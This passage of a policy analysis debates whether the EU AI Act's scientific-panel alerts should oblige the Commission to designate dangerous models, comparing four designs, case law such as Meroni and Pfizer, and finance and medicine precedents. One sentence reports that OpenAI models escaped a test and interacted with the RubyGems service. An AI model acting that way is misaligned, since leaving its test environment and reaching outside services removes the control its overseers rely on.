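Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They would like the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate the model and revise its guidelines to match. A slower alternative would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. The scientific panel could not solve the problem with an alert, because both grounds in Article 90 apply only to general-purpose models.

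## Should an alert bind the Commission?

### What the law requires now

The Act does not oblige the Commission to follow up an alert. Under Article 90(2), as published by the European Commission, the Commission "may exercise the powers" in that section of the Act to assess the matter. Anyone arguing that a duty already exists would have to rely on the European Commission's *Recital 163*, where alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which sounds much less optional.

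But a recital cannot create the duty. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's articles. Judges use recitals to interpret unclear wording, but "may" is clear enough. The two texts also barely conflict, because a letter to the provider is a follow-up too, and the recital mentions investigations only as an example. The recital does not list designation among the consequences of an alert.

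The Commission could not make designation compulsory by amending its implementing regulation either. It adopted the regulation under Article 68(1) of the Act, which concerns setting up the panel. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Parliament v Commission* (2014) that an implementing act may specify how a law works but may not amend or supplement it. A rule requiring designation after every alert would remove the discretion that Articles 52 and 90 give the Commission, so the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to introduce it.

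### Four designs

A "binding" alert could oblige the Commission to explain its decision, to investigate the model or to designate it. Together with pure advice, that makes four designs:

| Design | What the Commission must do after an alert | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing | Removing the duties in the implementing regulation |
| Decide and explain | Decide by a deadline and publish its reasons | Probably a new implementing regulation |
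| Investigate | Use its powers to examine the model, then decide | An amendment to the Act |
| Automatic designation | Designate the model | An amendment to the Act |

Under Article 90 alone, an alert is only advice. The European Commission's implementing regulation also requires the AI Office to evaluate each alert and decide whether to use its powers. But the Office can close an alert without giving reasons, so the current rules fall short of "decide and explain". The Commission could probably add a duty to give reasons without amending the Act, because it would still be free to choose the outcome.

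A duty to investigate would need careful wording. If one letter to the provider were enough, the AI Office could comply with little effort. To require a full evaluation, legislators would also have to settle whether Article 92 allows one for a model without systemic-risk status.

Automatic designation makes sense only for alerts on ground (b), that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status.

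### Arguments for compulsion

The Commission both conducts the EU's trade policy and enforces the AI Act, so it may hesitate to designate an American model while negotiating with Washington. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen has acknowledged that the US opposes international regulation of AI. If the law required designation, the Commission could tell American officials that it had no choice.

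This worry is plausible, but little public evidence suggests that trade has held enforcement back. In August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese startups, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Automatic designation would also protect only the designation decision from pressure. The Commission could still give in when deciding whether to check that the provider was meeting its new duties and whether to fine it. Lobbyists might turn to the panel, too, whose members depend on the Commission for reappointment every two years.

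The evidence of a staff shortage, which could cause delay, is better. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks support, and he has called for "political backing, resources, and technical expertise" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Office also can't count on companies to report every problem. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

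Automatic designation would shift the work of building a case against each model from a short-staffed AI Office to the panel, which would have to do it without pay and often without the provider's data. The Office would also have more models to supervise with the same staff. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies facing restrictions can say they have shut down one model and are using another. If a provider did this after designation, the panel might need to start again with the replacement.

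The panel's expertise is another reason to give it more power. Specialists who test models and follow the research may recognise a dangerous capability sooner than officials do, so the Commission should take their findings on capabilities very seriously. But designation also raises questions on which they have no special authority, such as whether the extra duties are proportionate for a small developer.

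### Objections and replies

The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a problem, which is enough to start an inquiry but a weak basis for imposing duties on a company. According to a recital in the Commission's implementing regulation, an alert needs at least a simple majority because of its "possible implications" for the provider. If binding alerts made those implications much heavier, the same reasoning would call for a larger majority. Supporters of binding alerts could require, for example, substantial evidence and a two-thirds vote. But the EU would then lose early warnings, unless the panel could still send non-binding alerts under the current rules.

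Automatic designation would also make a hearing for the provider nearly pointless, because the Commission would have to designate the model whatever the provider said. The panel could hear the provider before voting, though it would need staff and procedures to do so. Alternatively, an alert could trigger a temporary designation that lapsed after three months unless the Commission confirmed it after a hearing. A court might still ask why the provider could not be heard first.

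Binding alerts would also create an accountability problem, because the European Parliament can question the Commission and even force it to resign, but has no such power over the panel. A supporter of binding alerts could reply that the compute threshold already classifies models without waiting for an official's judgement. But elected legislators approved that threshold, providers can calculate in advance whether they will cross it, and they can contest the result. A panel vote on a long list of criteria with no fixed weights would be much harder to predict.

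The loose criteria also create a constitutional problem. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled against giving wide discretion to outside bodies. In a 2014 case on short selling, it allowed an EU agency to restrict certain trades because legislation defined the power narrowly and courts could review its use. If the Commission had to adopt the panel's decisions under the present criteria, a provider could argue that the panel had the kind of discretion *Meroni* forbids.

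Legislators could reduce that risk by letting a designation proposed by the panel take effect unless the Commission rejected it, with reasons, within a month. Similarly, under EU banking law, the Single Resolution Board's plan for dealing with a failing bank takes effect only if neither the Commission nor the Council objects within 24 hours. Designation would no longer be fully automatic, but the Commission could not prevent it by doing nothing.

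Finally, panel members would probably send fewer alerts if each one automatically led to a designation. They would expect the provider's lawyers to go through their evidence, and some who would now vote to pass on a suspicion might vote against doing so. Nobody can measure this effect yet. Supporters of binding alerts could reply that members may also send fewer advisory alerts if the AI Office keeps closing them and the work seems wasted.

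### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the panel looks at 100 models below the compute threshold, and 10 of them deserve designation. It sends alerts about 30 models, including 9 of those 10. If the Commission is free to decide, it designates 6 of the 9 and, by mistake, 2 of the other 21. All these numbers are invented, as are those for automatic designation in the table:

| Rule | Alerts | Correct designations | Wrong designations | Missed models |
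|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission decides | 30 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Automatic designation, same alerts | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Automatic designation, more cautious panel | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If the panel sent the same alerts, automatic designation would correctly designate three more models and wrongly designate 19 more. That is worthwhile if missing a model is more than about six times as bad as wrongly designating one (19 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3). Missing one might well be that much worse, since a missed model could help criminals attack hospitals, while the provider of a wrongly designated model mainly faces extra testing and paperwork and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

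But if the panel became more cautious, the designations would be no better than if the Commission decided. The AI Office would also hear nothing about three of the missed models, which it would otherwise have had to at least consider.

The benefit of automatic designation depends heavily on how well the Commission handles advisory alerts. If the Commission ignored all of them, automatic designation would add nine correct designations and 21 wrong ones, or about two mistakes for each model correctly designated. If the Commission correctly designated eight of those nine models and made only two mistakes, automatic designation would add one correct designation and 19 wrong ones. The case for making alerts binding is therefore strongest if the Commission turns out to neglect them, which nobody can know until it has received some.

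### What organisations and officials want

No organisation or official appears to have publicly asked for automatic designation. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, argued that the panel should be able to issue alerts by simple majority, on the assumption that an alert would not itself designate a model. It also wanted the AI Office to publish summaries of its decisions, partly so that businesses building on a model could prepare for a planned designation.

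The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted deadlines and also wanted the Commission to publish the AI Office's decisions on the panel's requests, with reasons. Its complaint about a lack of transparency also covered alerts, so its position is close to "decide and explain". Two other responses to the same consultation, ACM's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) and The App Association's *Feedback of ACT* (2024), focus mainly on the experts' backgrounds and do not discuss what should follow an alert.

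CCIA Europe, a trade association, would almost certainly oppose automatic designation, judging by its 2026 response on model evaluations. It wanted the Commission to have evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk before ordering urgent measures, to demand access to a model only as a last resort, and to use evaluators independent of the Commission. Since it wants these safeguards for an investigation, it is unlikely to accept designation based on suspicion.

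In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, sent an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, for example about their use of compute. Uuk does not list binding alerts among the demands, which are mainly that the Commission use the powers it already has.

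Virkkunen, who called the existing rules adequate in October, had already said in June that the Act did not need updating for AI agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Dunya News reports that she also expects the panel's recommendations to inform the Commission's work, which suggests an advisory role. The Commission describes the panel as an "expert advisory body". None of these statements is specifically about alerts, and all of them are compatible with a duty to give reasons.

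### Act or explain in finance and medicine

The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, can make recommendations to the Commission, national governments and financial supervisors. Under the Board's founding regulation of 2010, a recommendation includes a timeline for a response, and the recipient must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. If the Board finds the justification inadequate, it can inform the Council, but it can't force the recipient to act.

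The Board can also issue a warning, which does not oblige the recipient to reply. A warning needs only a simple majority, while a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The AI Act gives the scientific panel one instrument, the qualified alert, for both warnings and recommendations. Legislators could follow the Board's model by keeping the alert as it is and adding a formal recommendation to designate, which would need more votes and evidence than an alert and would oblige the Commission to respond.

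The comparison has limits. Central bank governors hold most of the votes on the Board, so its recommendations carry political weight that the panel's 60 academics and specialists may lack. The Board's recommendations also tend to concern policy for whole markets, whereas an alert names one company's product, which makes publishing the exchange riskier. The AI Act's new four-month procedure for requests from national authorities is a closer model.

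The Commission decides whether to approve many medicines after the European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion. A 2004 regulation requires the Commission to explain in detail any difference between its decision and the opinion. The Commission rarely departs from the Agency's advice, but in 2012 it refused to approve Orphacol, for rare liver disorders, although the Agency had recommended the treatment. The manufacturer sued, and in 2013 the General Court rejected the Commission's grounds and annulled the refusal.

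The Agency's opinions rest on much more evidence than an alert needs. Its experts spend months studying the company's own data and question the company before they vote. The scientific panel may have only public test results and a suspicion, so a page of reasons from the Commission might be a fair answer to an alert. The medicines rule would fit better at a later stage, after the AI Office had evaluated the model and the panel had given a full opinion on the results.

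### The *Pfizer* judgment

EU courts have also required reasons for departing from scientific advice. In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it feared that bacteria would become resistant to related drugs used in people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban.

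The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) in 2002. It held that EU institutions may disregard a scientific opinion, because experts have scientific but not democratic legitimacy. But an institution that does so must give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. This reasoning supports "decide and explain" over automatic designation.

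The judgment probably does not already oblige the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert. Pfizer was contesting a ban on its product, whereas closing an alert imposes nothing on anyone, and the provider would welcome it. The panel has no legal personality, so it could not sue in its own name. A member state could try, but it would have to persuade the court that closing an alert has legal effects, and it might never learn that the alert existed. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but the Commission could argue that this does not cover an internal decision to take no action.

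Even if a court applied *Pfizer*, the AI Office might not have to write much. The scientific committee in that case had delivered a finished risk assessment, while the panel may send an alert on suspicion alone. The Office could perhaps answer an alert that contains little evidence in a few paragraphs, but one with detailed test results would need a fuller reply.

*Pfizer* matters more if the Commission designates a model against the panel's advice, because the provider could then sue and demand reasons as rigorous as the panel's own. If the Commission does not designate a model after the panel has warned about it, probably only the EU's institutions and national governments could bring a case.
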